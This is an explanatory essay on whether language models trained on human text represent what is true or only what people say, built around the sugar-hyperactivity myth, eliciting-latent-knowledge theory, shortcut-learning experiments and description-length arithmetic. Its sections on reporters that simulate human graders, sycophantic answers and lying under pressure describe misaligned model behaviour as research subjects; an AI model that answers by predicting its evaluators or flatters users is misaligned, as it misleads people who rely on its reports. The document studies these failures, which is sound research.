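# Simplicity bias, shortcut learning and whether a world model confuses what is true with what people say

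## What is true and what people say: the question and its terms

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Some claims that people often write are false, such as the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive. A network can become good at predicting such text by representing only who says that sugar has this effect, or by also representing, separately, whether it does. Both kinds of network will correctly predict that a parent at a birthday party blames the cake for the children's hyperactivity. When someone asks whether the parent is right, only the second kind has more to use than who says so.

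Researchers have found that neural networks tend to learn simple functions among those that fit their training data. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is a reason to expect a network to track only what people say, since also tracking what is true seems to add complexity. Whether this happens matters to anyone who hopes to learn from an AI system something that people do not already believe.

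### The sugar claim

In a YouGov poll from June 2024, 75% of American adults said it was definitely or probably true that sugar makes children hyperactive. Roughly half of Americans believed it at least partly because of personal experience. *The Prevalence of Educational Neuromyths among Hungarian Pre-Service Teachers* found that 62.4% of trainee teachers accepted the related claim that children are less attentive after sugary drinks or snacks. *Sugar* (Ansel, 2022) traces the idea to a single study from the mid-1970s, in which a doctor took sugar out of one child's diet and the child's behaviour improved. Snopes points to the Feingold diet of the same decade, and people seem to have remembered mainly the part about sugar.

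Controlled trials do not support the claim. *The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children* (1995) pooled 23 studies in which each child received both sugar and an artificial sweetener, without the children, parents or research staff knowing which was which. For all 14 kinds of measurement, the 95% confidence interval around the average effect included zero. In one of the larger trials, *Effects of diets high in sucrose or aspartame* (1994), whole families followed three successive three-week diets, one high in sugar and two with sweeteners. The 23 schoolchildren whose parents had described them as sensitive to sugar showed no significant difference between the diets on any of 39 measures of behaviour and cognition.

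Parents' expectations are another explanation for what they see. In *Effects of sugar ingestion expectancies on mother-child interactions* (1994), 35 boys aged five to seven all drank a placebo, but the experimenters told some of the mothers that it was a large dose of sugar. Those mothers rated their sons as significantly more hyperactive than the other mothers did, so their ratings followed what they believed about the drink.

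Some evidence points the other way. *Behavioral effects of sucrose on preschool children*, also a controlled trial, found a "rather subtle" worsening of behaviour and task performance, strongest 45 to 60 minutes after the drink. *Nutritional Criminology* objects that the sugar industry funded early trials by Mark Wolraich, who then cited them in the 1995 meta-analysis, and that a sweetener makes a poor placebo if it disturbs behaviour too. The placebo objection has some force, but it would explain why the three-diet trial found no difference only if aspartame and saccharin both disturbed children about as much as sugar does. The meta-analysis does not rule out a small effect, or effects in some children. So let X be the popular claim that sugar, in the amounts children ordinarily eat, makes children in general noticeably hyperactive. There is good evidence that X is false.

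### Two models of the same text

A world model is a set of variables, and the ways they depend on one another, that a system uses to forecast what it will observe. Some of the variables are hidden, meaning the system never observes them and has to infer them from others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine. Sunshine affects the readings, so the system can still make a good guess at it. What counts as hidden depends on the observer. Neptune was hidden for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but not for Johann Galle once he found it with a telescope in 1846.

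A system that learns from text observes assertions. An assertion is the event that a source said or wrote X, whether or not X is true. A truth variable is a hidden variable that stands for whether X is true, regardless of who says so. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe Scientist AI, a proposed design that keeps the two separate in the training data. Central to the design is treating "X is true" as one possible explanation of the observation "Author A wrote X". Alternatively, the author may have been joking, may have read the claim somewhere, or may be a mother who calls her child hyperactive because an experimenter has just told her the child had a large dose of sugar.

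A model that has only the assertions (an assertion model) can learn who says what, and where, so it need not answer like an opinion poll. Three adults in four say that sugar makes children hyperactive, but the model can still answer "no" when asked whether it does. Ansel also answers no, in an article for a dietitians' website with the full title "Sugar: Does it Really Cause Hyperactivity?", and text that opens with a question of that form usually goes on to debunk something. The same model can then advise a worried parent, in the voice of other parents, to keep the cake away before bedtime. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes the same pattern in an imagined model, which completes "What happens if you break a mirror?" with seven years of bad luck but calls that a superstition when someone asks whether it is true, because each answer is a good prediction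 of text.

In a model with a truth variable that it uses to answer, both replies depend on the same value, so the answer should not change with the phrasing. The two models differ more clearly in how they respond to new evidence. At a time when many parents had written about sugar but nobody had published a placebo-controlled trial, the assertion model answers "yes", with about the confidence that people in its data show. The other model has to estimate how likely the parents' reports would be if X were false. If parents who expect hyperactivity report it whether or not X is true, their reports carry no information about X, however many there are, and the model should stay close to its initial probability. When the first trials appear, the probability of X drops, while the forecast of what parents will say, which is all the assertion model has, hardly changes.

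Truth-assertion collapse is the failure in which a model's answer to "is X true?" is in effect its prediction of whether people say X.

### Two places where the collapse can happen

It helps to divide a system into a predictor, which models the world and forecasts observations, and a reporter, which answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. This division comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a system to report what it knows, including what its trainers cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry that trainers who want a direct translator, a reporter that translates what the predictor represents, will instead get a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a human would believe.

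Collapse in the predictor means that the model never forms a truth variable. It learns only what people say, such as that parents say one thing about sugar and dietitians another. Collapse in the reporter means that the model has a truth variable, and may use it to forecast how a trial will turn out, but answers "is X true?" by predicting what people would assert.

A wrong answer about sugar looks the same in both cases, so answers alone cannot show which has happened. To show that a predictor has not collapsed, researchers need to find something inside it that follows the truth when truth and common belief differ. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction of a probe for whether people of a given era believed a false statement is nearly at right angles to that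 of a probe for truth. This is the right kind of evidence, but the paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. To show that a *reporter* has not collapsed, researchers need to compare what the model represents with what it answers, again on claims that people get wrong. A better way of reading out the truth variable may be enough if the model has one. Otherwise, no way of asking will help, and the training data or the design would have to change.

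Some of the theory covers only the reporter. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model contains the same variables as the world, which rules out collapse in the predictor. They acknowledge this limitation when they ask what an honest answer would be if the question is about a variable that matches nothing in the system's world model.

### Ignorance, lying and flattery

A model that hasn't collapsed can also give a false answer about sugar, for example because it lacks evidence. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it reports the most probable value under the system's own model. A model whose only evidence was a few misleading studies could answer "yes" honestly and be wrong. More evidence about sugar would correct it, whereas a collapsed model's answer would change only if people started to say something else.

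A model can lie only if it has a belief to contradict. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for lying by pressuring a model to state a falsehood, then asking about the same proposition three times without pressure. It counts the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief shown in its other answers. A model that confuses what is true with what people say could repeat a popular falsehood and still get a perfect honesty score. It would answer "yes" both with and without pressure, and the benchmark would treat the unpressured "yes" as its belief. Because the benchmark separates honesty from accuracy, it would classify the answer as inaccurate but not dishonest.

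A sycophantic, or flattering, model shifts its answer towards the views of the person asking. We can test for this by changing the opinion the user states while keeping the question the same. A collapsed model may not change its answer, because that answer depends on what people in general say. The two failures overlap when the people who grade a model's answers are also its users, because a model that predicts its graders' opinions is then both sycophantic and collapsed.

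*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a test for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often give them, and suggested that larger models were unlikely to fix the problem. *AI Deception* (2023), which reports that GPT-4 got less than 60% of the test's multiple-choice questions right, attributes the errors to the training goal: "Mimicking text is a different goal than accurately modeling the world." These are old models, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The explanation also doesn't settle whether a model confuses what is true with what people say, because a network with a good truth variable would still produce imitative falsehoods if its task were to continue a superstitious person's text.

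### Bits, entropy and code length

The simplicity of two models is usually compared in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Reporting the result of a fair coin toss takes one bit, so reporting 1,000 tosses takes 1,000 bits.

Suppose now that the coin lands heads nine times in ten. A sender who knows this can save space by giving long runs of heads short codes and accepting longer codes for the rare tails. The best possible code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome of probability $p$, which comes to 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 for tails. (Fractions of a bit make sense because one code can cover many tosses together.) The average cost per toss is the entropy of the coin:

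$$H = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

A thousand tosses now take about 469 bits. A sender who wrongly treats the coin as fair still needs 1,000, so better prediction and shorter code are the same thing. Code length therefore also suits language models, whose standard training objective is to minimize $-\log p$ of the next piece of text.

The receiver also needs to know the bias to decode the message. If there are 128 possible biases, specifying one takes seven bits. The description length, which counts the model plus the data given the model, is then 7 + 469 = 476 bits. For ten tosses, the total is about 12 bits with the bias, compared with 10 if the sender assumes a fair coin and has no bias to send. Including the bias makes the description shorter from around 14 tosses.

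The conversion from probability to bits works for models and strategies as well as for data. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) applies it to the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves in a row, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$, so picking out a winning strategy takes roughly 664 bits.

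We can model each American adult's answer to the poll question about the sugar claim as a toss that comes up "yes" 75% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits per answer. Encoding a truth variable takes some extra bits, and adding it shortens the total description only if knowing whether X is true saves more bits than that in encoding what people go on to write.

### The argument in four premises

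With these terms, the case for expecting collapse goes as follows.

1. A model with a truth variable and an assertion model both fit the training data.
2. The assertion model is simpler.
3. Training selects the simpler of two models that fit.
4. The choice shows up where people are wrong.

If the first three hold, a model trained on human text answers "is X true?" by predicting what people say. The fourth makes this matter in practice and allows an experiment to detect it.

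The theory of ELK supports the claim that both models fit. Christiano and colleagues point out that if human labellers make no mistakes, a reporter that translates and a reporter that simulates humans give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this. If the evaluator is always right during training but would err somewhere outside it, and the training method does not favour any system over others that perform equally well, then the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Simplicity bias violates the second condition because it favours some systems over others that perform equally well, so it could lead to either the translator or the simulator.

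The simulator may also fit the training data better, if labellers make mistakes that a model can learn to predict. Training can then favour it even without a bias towards simplicity. Bengio and colleagues instead expect a model that represents what is true to have an advantage, because one fact about the world can explain what many separate sources write, and a model that contains the fact can predict them all more simply.

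Which model is simpler may depend on whether the collapse happens in the predictor or the reporter. A truth variable adds to the predictor's length, so it must shorten the encoding of the text by at least as much to be worth including. If the predictor already contains the variable when someone trains a reporter, the relevant comparison is between the complexity of reading it out and the complexity of working out what a human would say. The second premise could easily be true of the predictor and false of the reporter, or the reverse. As for the third premise, simplicity bias is a finding about the functions that trained networks compute, and the claim that it ranks whole models of the world by their length in bits is a further assumption.

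When people are right, the two models give the same answer and nobody can tell them apart. People are wrong about sugar, but this is an easy case because someone ran the trials and published the correction, which an assertion model can repeat. When nobody has noticed an error yet, there is no correction to repeat, and nobody can mark the answer wrong.

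## Which features neural networks prefer, and when more data changes the preference

The third premise in the case for collapse is that training selects the simpler of two models that fit the data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Experimenters train a network on pictures that each contain two clues to the right answer, then test it on pictures where the clues conflict to see which one it relies on. The preferences are strong and easy to reproduce, but it is less clear what property the networks prefer, because researchers use "simple" in at least four senses.

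### Four meanings of "simple"

A function has a *short description* if a few bits are enough to specify it, and it takes *little computation* if a small network can compute it. A function can have a short description and still take a lot of computation. For example, a program of a few lines can produce the digits of π, but it has to run for a long time to reach the billionth. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses the computational sense of simplicity, because it detects shortcuts with a deliberately small network. The reasoning is that problems such as vision took millions of years of evolution to solve, so a trivial solution to one of them probably exploits something peculiar to the dataset.

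A feature is *fast to learn* if a network learns it in few training steps or from few examples. Stripes that alternate between two classes have a short description however many there are, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) note in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that gradient-based training, the standard method for neural networks, fails on such patterns when there are many stripes. A feature is *easy to extract* if it is large, bright, repeated or otherwise prominent in the input. Doubling the size of a circle in a picture makes it easier to extract but doesn't change the length of the rule "circle means class A".

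What a network learns about the sugar claim depends largely on whether training favours features that are easy to extract or short descriptions. Assertions are very easy to extract because what parents wrote is in the text, whereas a truth variable has to be inferred. A preference for easily extracted features should therefore lead networks to track assertions. If networks favour short descriptions instead, it is unclear which they would track, because one fact may account for many assertions.

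### Shortcuts and the simplest feature

A shortcut is a feature that a network learns in place of the intended one, and that predicts well in training but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. BERT, an early language model, picked the correct argument more often than chance by checking for the word "not".

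Their own demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, every star was in the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. A standard three-layer network classified new pictures arranged the same way well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. Location, shape and size (the moons had fewer white pixels) each distinguished stars from moons in the training data, so nothing in the data indicated which feature people had in mind. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it hard to use location.

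Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will solve shortcut learning, because they usually contain the same biases. For example, the share of cows standing on grass is about the same in a million photographs as in a thousand.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" puts part of the blame on discriminative learning, in which a network only has to separate the classes and can use any feature that does so. A classifier that separates cats from elephants by skin texture needs no model of what a cat looks like. A language model predicts the text itself, so this explanation may apply to it less, but the paper reports that pretraining BERT and GPT-2 on unlabelled text did not get rid of shortcuts. Although the paper calls shortcuts easier to learn, its stars and moons example only shows which rule the network learned and does not measure simplicity in any of the four senses.

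Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and all negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. In what they call a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate over five stretches of the line, so separating them takes four cuts. More cuts generally require more units in a small network, so this definition is closest to defining simplicity as low computation.

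In one of their datasets, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to classify perfectly. One needed a single cut, and the other 49 were 5-slabs. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection to the label. Shuffling the one-cut feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slabs at once changed neither performance nor the network's confidence. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with 249 complex features and one simple one.

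For the image version, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. After training on 50,000 of these pairs, four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs did not change their outputs, even though one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In this experiment, though, they did not count the pieces of any boundary. They assumed the digits were the simple half by analogy with the one-cut feature. Digits are also cleaner and quicker to learn than photographs, so the image experiment can't distinguish between the four meanings of "simple".

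In another experiment, they added noise to the one-cut feature so that it could give the right class only 95% of the time, while each of the other features, now 7-slabs, still gave it every time. The networks relied on the noisy feature anyway and got about 95% of new examples right. When that feature was removed, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100%. This result goes beyond premise 3, which only concerns models that fit equally well. On the training data, though, the networks were right 98.4 to 99.9% of the time. They had presumably memorized most of the exceptions, and a simple rule plus a list of exceptions fit that data about as well as the slabs would have.

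### Learning speed and ease of extraction

Networks may prefer some features partly because the first feature a network learns stops it from learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

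During training, each example pushes on the network's weights in proportion to how wrong the network still is about it. Let $m$ be the network's output in favour of the correct one of two classes. The loss on the example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of the push is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The push is 0.5 at the start of training, when $m=0$. Once some feature has raised $m$ to 5, the push falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. A second feature in the same examples then gets hardly any signal, however informative it is. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength.

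They illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows it has no errors left to learn from. They would accept a network that learned the arrows if it also learned chess. Similarly, a network that predicts what graders will say could have no errors left from which to learn what is true.

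Their best-known test uses coloured digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matches the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. They then changed the loss to penalize large outputs, so that no single feature could push $m$ very high, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. A network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0%. With the new loss, the network still learned colour, but it learned shape as well and was less confident about colour, so shape could decide the answer when the two disagreed. They chose the settings with access to the test data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be in practice, where nobody knows in advance which feature will fail.

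Simplicity bias alone may not explain the 23.7%. The experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85%. Colour was faster to learn, but it was also the more accurate predictor on the training data, so even a network with no bias towards simplicity could have come to rely on it.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their artificial datasets contain a core feature and a shortcut, and they can change the predictivity and availability of each independently. They make a feature more available by multiplying its values, and can make it less available by passing it through several layers of a random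 network, which a learner then has to undo. They also compute how much the best possible classifier would rely on each feature. Shortcut bias is the trained network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that amount, so it excludes reliance that the shortcut's predictivity justifies.

When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the louder, or more available, one. When the shortcut was 64 times as loud as the other feature, they over-relied on it even when it predicted the label only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. It was weak in networks without a nonlinear activation function (the step between layers that lets a network compute more than weighted sums), but a single hidden layer with such a function was enough to produce it. Under simplifying assumptions, Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks have no availability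 bias, and that networks with ReLU, the most common activation function, always favour the more available of two equally predictive features.

The bias also appeared when networks classified birds in photographs where the background usually indicated the kind of bird. The networks used the background more than the best classifier would. They did better on birds in the wrong habitat when the experimenters enlarged the bird, or removed colour or patches from the background.

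This is the clearest evidence on the sense of "simple" that is worst for the truth variable, which is how easily a feature can be extracted from the input. Multiplying a feature by 64 barely changes the length of the rule that uses it, so the networks were choosing the feature that was easier to extract rather than the one with the shorter description.

### Shorter functions, and designs that weaken the bias

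The most direct evidence on whether networks prefer functions with short descriptions comes from a system small enough to measure completely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, such lists. They estimated the description length $K$ of a list using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the list has repeated patterns that a compression program can exploit.

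They first drew random weights a hundred million times, without training, and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a given function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the function's complexity in bits. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random would nearly always be complex.

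Then they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit 64 inputs perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The trained networks did much better if the target function was simple, and they typically settled on a function even simpler than the target. The researchers weakened this bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. The resulting networks typically settled on functions more complex than the target and did worse on simple targets. As the training set grew, the functions that networks were likely to find clustered closer to the target's complexity.

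When simplicity is measured in bits, premise 3 holds in this system as a claim about probabilities, and the bias exists before training starts. Gradient starvation, which arises during training, would add to it. But Mingard and colleagues measured the length of a list of outputs. We can't tell from that length whether a network has a truth variable, because it might produce the same outputs with or without one.

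The bias also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU activation function with a flexible curve and searched for the shape that generalized best on each task. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls between training examples, a rough proxy for description length. For image classification, starting the search from ReLU led to a curve very close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. On tables of data, which often require abrupt changes in the output, the learned curves produced more complex functions and closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees.

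They also repeated the test with digits and photographs in the same picture. Networks with ReLU relied entirely on the digits, so when only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than chance (10%). Activation functions tuned for the photographs made the networks rely more on the photographs, but with enough training these networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, also have a simplicity bias, according to earlier work that Teney and colleagues cite. In transformers that forecast time series, the bias varies with how the network reads its input. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that a model that grouped its input into blocks of 16 steps largely missed rapid oscillations, while a version that read one step at a time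 could capture some of them. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for image classifiers, but it is a claim about the designs people happen to use rather than about learning in general.

### How much data it takes to change the preference

None of this explains when a network will give up a simple feature for a better one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an answer based on description length. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the model $p$ with the shortest total description, that is, the one that minimizes

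$$L(p) + N \cdot d(p).$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $d(p)$ is the average number of extra bits the model uses to encode a label, compared with a model that has the true probabilities. (Formally, $d(p)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, averaged over inputs.) The model is written down only once, but its prediction errors add bits for every example.

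Take a simple model 1 and a more complex but more accurate model 2. With little data, the first term dominates and model 1 is cheaper. With a lot of data, model 2 is. The two totals are equal when

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2)-L(p_1)}{d(p_1)-d(p_2)},$$

which is the difference in model cost divided by the difference in excess bits per example. This is the crossover. Making the complex model longer moves it to larger datasets, and so does making the simple model more accurate.

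If the simple model already predicts as well as the complex one, the denominator is zero and there is no crossover. In the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, the digit alone gave the label every time, so a more complex model that also used the photograph could not predict any better. Likewise, if the people who train a reporter make no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well, and no amount of data of that kind will change which one training favors.

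To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a new version of the coloured-digit task. The network again has to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Each picture belongs to one of two environments, and red means a high digit in one and a low digit in the other. The rightmost column of pixels contains a watermark drawn from a bank of patterns specific to the environment. A network can therefore use the digit's shape, the colour alone, or the colour and watermark together, since the watermark shows what the colour means.

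In scenario A there is no watermark, and three quarters of the pictures come from one environment. Colour then gives the right label 75% of the time, while shape always does. The colour model is the shortcut because it is simple but would fail if the mix of environments changed. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when data is scarce and switch to shape when there is more, and the trained networks did so.

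In an idealized case, a colour clue that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, the same as the answers to the sugar poll, while a perfect shape model leaves none. If the shape model took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the crossover would come at 1,000/0.81, or about 1,230 examples. A more accurate shortcut takes more data to displace. If colour were right 90% of the time, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the crossover would come at about 2,130 examples.

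In Scenario B, the model that uses the robust feature, shape, is now the simpler one. The two environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. The experimenters also flip 15% of the labels, which limits shape to 85% accuracy. But colour follows the label after flipping, so a network that can recognise the environment can use colour to predict every label. To recognise the environment, it has to memorize 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment. Shape leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, which the watermark model can remove.

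*In scenario B, more data moves the network away from the robust feature.* The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. On pictures from a new environment with new watermarks, the memorized patterns would be useless, but the shape of the digit would work as well as before. A smaller dataset would have prevented this problem. So simplicity bias can favour the robust feature, and we can expect enough data to lead a network to the right feature only when that feature is also the most predictive one.

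Text has features similar to watermarks, such as the name of a website, the tone of a post and the words around a claim. These help to predict what the author will say about sugar, and a model can keep memorizing more of them as it gets more text. More data will favour a better model of who says what if these details predict assertions better than the facts do, and it will also favour a truth variable if that improves the predictions too. How many bits each one saves on a body of testimony is a separate calculation.

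The comparison with real networks needs a value for $L(p)$, but nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network. Marty and colleagues estimate it by prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train a network on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. Early labels take many bits because the network still predicts badly. The estimate of $L(p)$ is the total number of bits sent minus the number the labels would have taken under the final network. To get a separate estimate for each feature, they shuffle all the other features.

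They then train ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes, shuffle one feature at a time in the test data, and record the dataset size at which the most important feature changes. The correlation between the predicted and observed crossover sizes was 0.976 across all their configurations. As the formula predicts, networks stopped relying on noisier shortcuts at smaller dataset sizes, and they needed more data to move away from shape when the bank of watermarks was larger.

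The fit is impressive, but it tests description length less directly than it may seem, because prequential coding treats a model as simple if a network learns it from few examples. Of the four meanings, the experiment measures fast learning and uses it to estimate short description. It shows that we can predict which of several features a network will use from how fast it learns each one alone and how predictive each one is. We don't yet know whether another measure of length, such as the size of the shortest program, would predict the crossovers equally well.

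The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because the method requires training from scratch many times. Near a crossover, they used both features for a while instead of switching abruptly as the theory predicts. The theory cannot represent this because each of its candidate models uses a separate set of features.

### From pictures to text

Some evidence suggests that language models take shortcuts in reasoning. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave six models 1,360 scenarios that call for causal reasoning, and counted how often a model treated a correlation as if it showed what an intervention would do. The rate was 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.7% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its errors when the researchers told it only that its answer was wrong, and 77.6% when they criticized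 its causal reasoning, although the second figure comes from only about 50 cases.

All of these models are now out of date, and the rates depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 15.1% to 3.8% in a larger run with new prompts. Chang and Geng did not measure the simplicity of the two kinds of reasoning, so the errors need not come from simplicity bias. The study concerns cause and correlation rather than truth and assertion, but one of its arguments applies to both. When sound reasoning and a shortcut give the same answer to a question, neither next-word prediction nor a reward for correct answers can favour the sound reasoning.

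The image experiments give much firmer results, but they depend on features that an experimenter can define and control. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why researchers work with partly artificial images such as coloured digits. Shah and colleagues stacked digits and photographs in one image, so they could shuffle the photographs and leave the digits unchanged. An experimenter can't similarly change whether sugar makes children hyperactive while keeping everything people wrote about it the same. Training small models on artificial text that contradicts itself comes closer to this kind of control, because the experimenter decides what is true.

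More fundamentally, the digit and the photograph are separate parts of the picture, whereas truth and assertion are two ways to interpret the same sentence. A parent's post about sugar is an assertion, and it may also be evidence about sugar. A truth variable therefore adds to the assertion model, whereas a shape model replaces a colour model. Ease of extraction may therefore matter less than the sugar example suggests. Assertions are certainly easier to extract, but a model that extracts them can still benefit from inferring what explains them.

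Gradient starvation should also be weaker in text. It requires the first feature to bring the error on an example close to zero, as the digit did for every stacked image. The error rarely gets that low in next-word prediction, because people are not predictable enough. A model that has learned only the overall result of the sugar poll still can't predict each person's answer with confidence, and the remaining error keeps training it to use any other feature that improves its predictions. A truth variable may or may not be such a feature. A reporter that learns from consistent graders is closer to the image classifiers, since it may get every training answer right by predicting the grader.

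Finally, how easily a network learns a feature depends on what the network already contains. Marty and colleagues trained networks from random weights, but they suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn, so that a network can adopt them with fewer examples. A truth variable that a pretrained language model already contains might likewise be easy for a reporter to use. However, pretraining does not stop networks from favouring features that are easy to extract. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds also had an outsized influence on networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

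## The cost in bits of three ways to model a body of testimony

Premise 2 in the case for collapse is that the assertion model is simpler than a model with a truth variable. For a predictor trained on text, this is true only if a truth variable adds more bits to the model than it saves in encoding the text. Two small examples with invented figures show when the saving is larger.

Take a large collection of yes-or-no claims like the one about sugar, half of them true, with several people's reports on each. There are at least three ways to model the reports:

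- Model (a) predicts each assertion on its own.
- Model (b) gives each claim a hidden variable for popular belief, which causes the assertions.
- Model (c) gives each claim a truth variable and adds a model of how people come to report the truth.

### Five reports per claim

Suppose each claim has five reports, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. "Yes" and "no" are equally common, so model (a) needs one bit per report and five per claim.

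A model with a shared cause can encode the reports in fewer bits. It uses one bit for the value of the cause, then encodes only which reports depart from it. A report that matches the cause nine times in ten takes 0.47 bits, like the biased coin earlier, so the total is 1 + 5 × 0.47 = 3.34 bits. The best possible code is slightly shorter, at 3.30 bits, because five reports nearly always reveal the cause and stating it separately repeats some of what they contain. With that code, the shared cause saves 1.70 bits a claim. If the part of the model that infers the cause adds 10,000 bits, the savings offset this after 10,000/1.70, or about 5,900 claims.

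Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) give the general formula in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*. The most that a hidden common cause can save on observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ is their total correlation,

$$TC = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n),$$

which is the cost of encoding them separately minus the cost of encoding them together. Here it is 5 − 3.30 = 1.70 bits. Observations that are independent of one another have a total correlation of zero, and a common cause can save nothing on them.

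The hidden variable has to pay for its own values, or it could explain anything. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019) make this point in *We Are Not Your Real Parents*, which uses description length to decide whether one quantity causes another or a hidden factor causes both. It is always possible to invent a factor that fits, for instance by making it a copy of the data. In the example, a hidden variable that simply listed all five reports would make the reports free, but would itself cost five bits. (*LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear relationships.)

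A model can also achieve the full reduction in code length without an explicit hidden variable. If it reads the reports in order and predicts each from the ones before, the first takes one bit and the second takes 0.68, because two reports agree 82% of the time. All five still take 3.30 bits in total. Language models predict text this way, so a short code shows only that a model keeps some running summary of what people have said about a claim.

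### Why the reports cannot show which cause it is

The 90% is how often people report the truth in model (c) and how often they repeat the popular belief in model (b). Both models give every possible set of five reports the same probability, so both need 3.30 bits a claim, and more reports of the same kind will never distinguish between them. Compression favors a model with a common cause, but it doesn't determine whether that cause is the truth. If (c) has truth influencing popular belief, which then influences the reports, it has one more variable than (b) and predicts the reports no better. On data like these, premise 2 is correct, and the shortest description has no variable for the truth.

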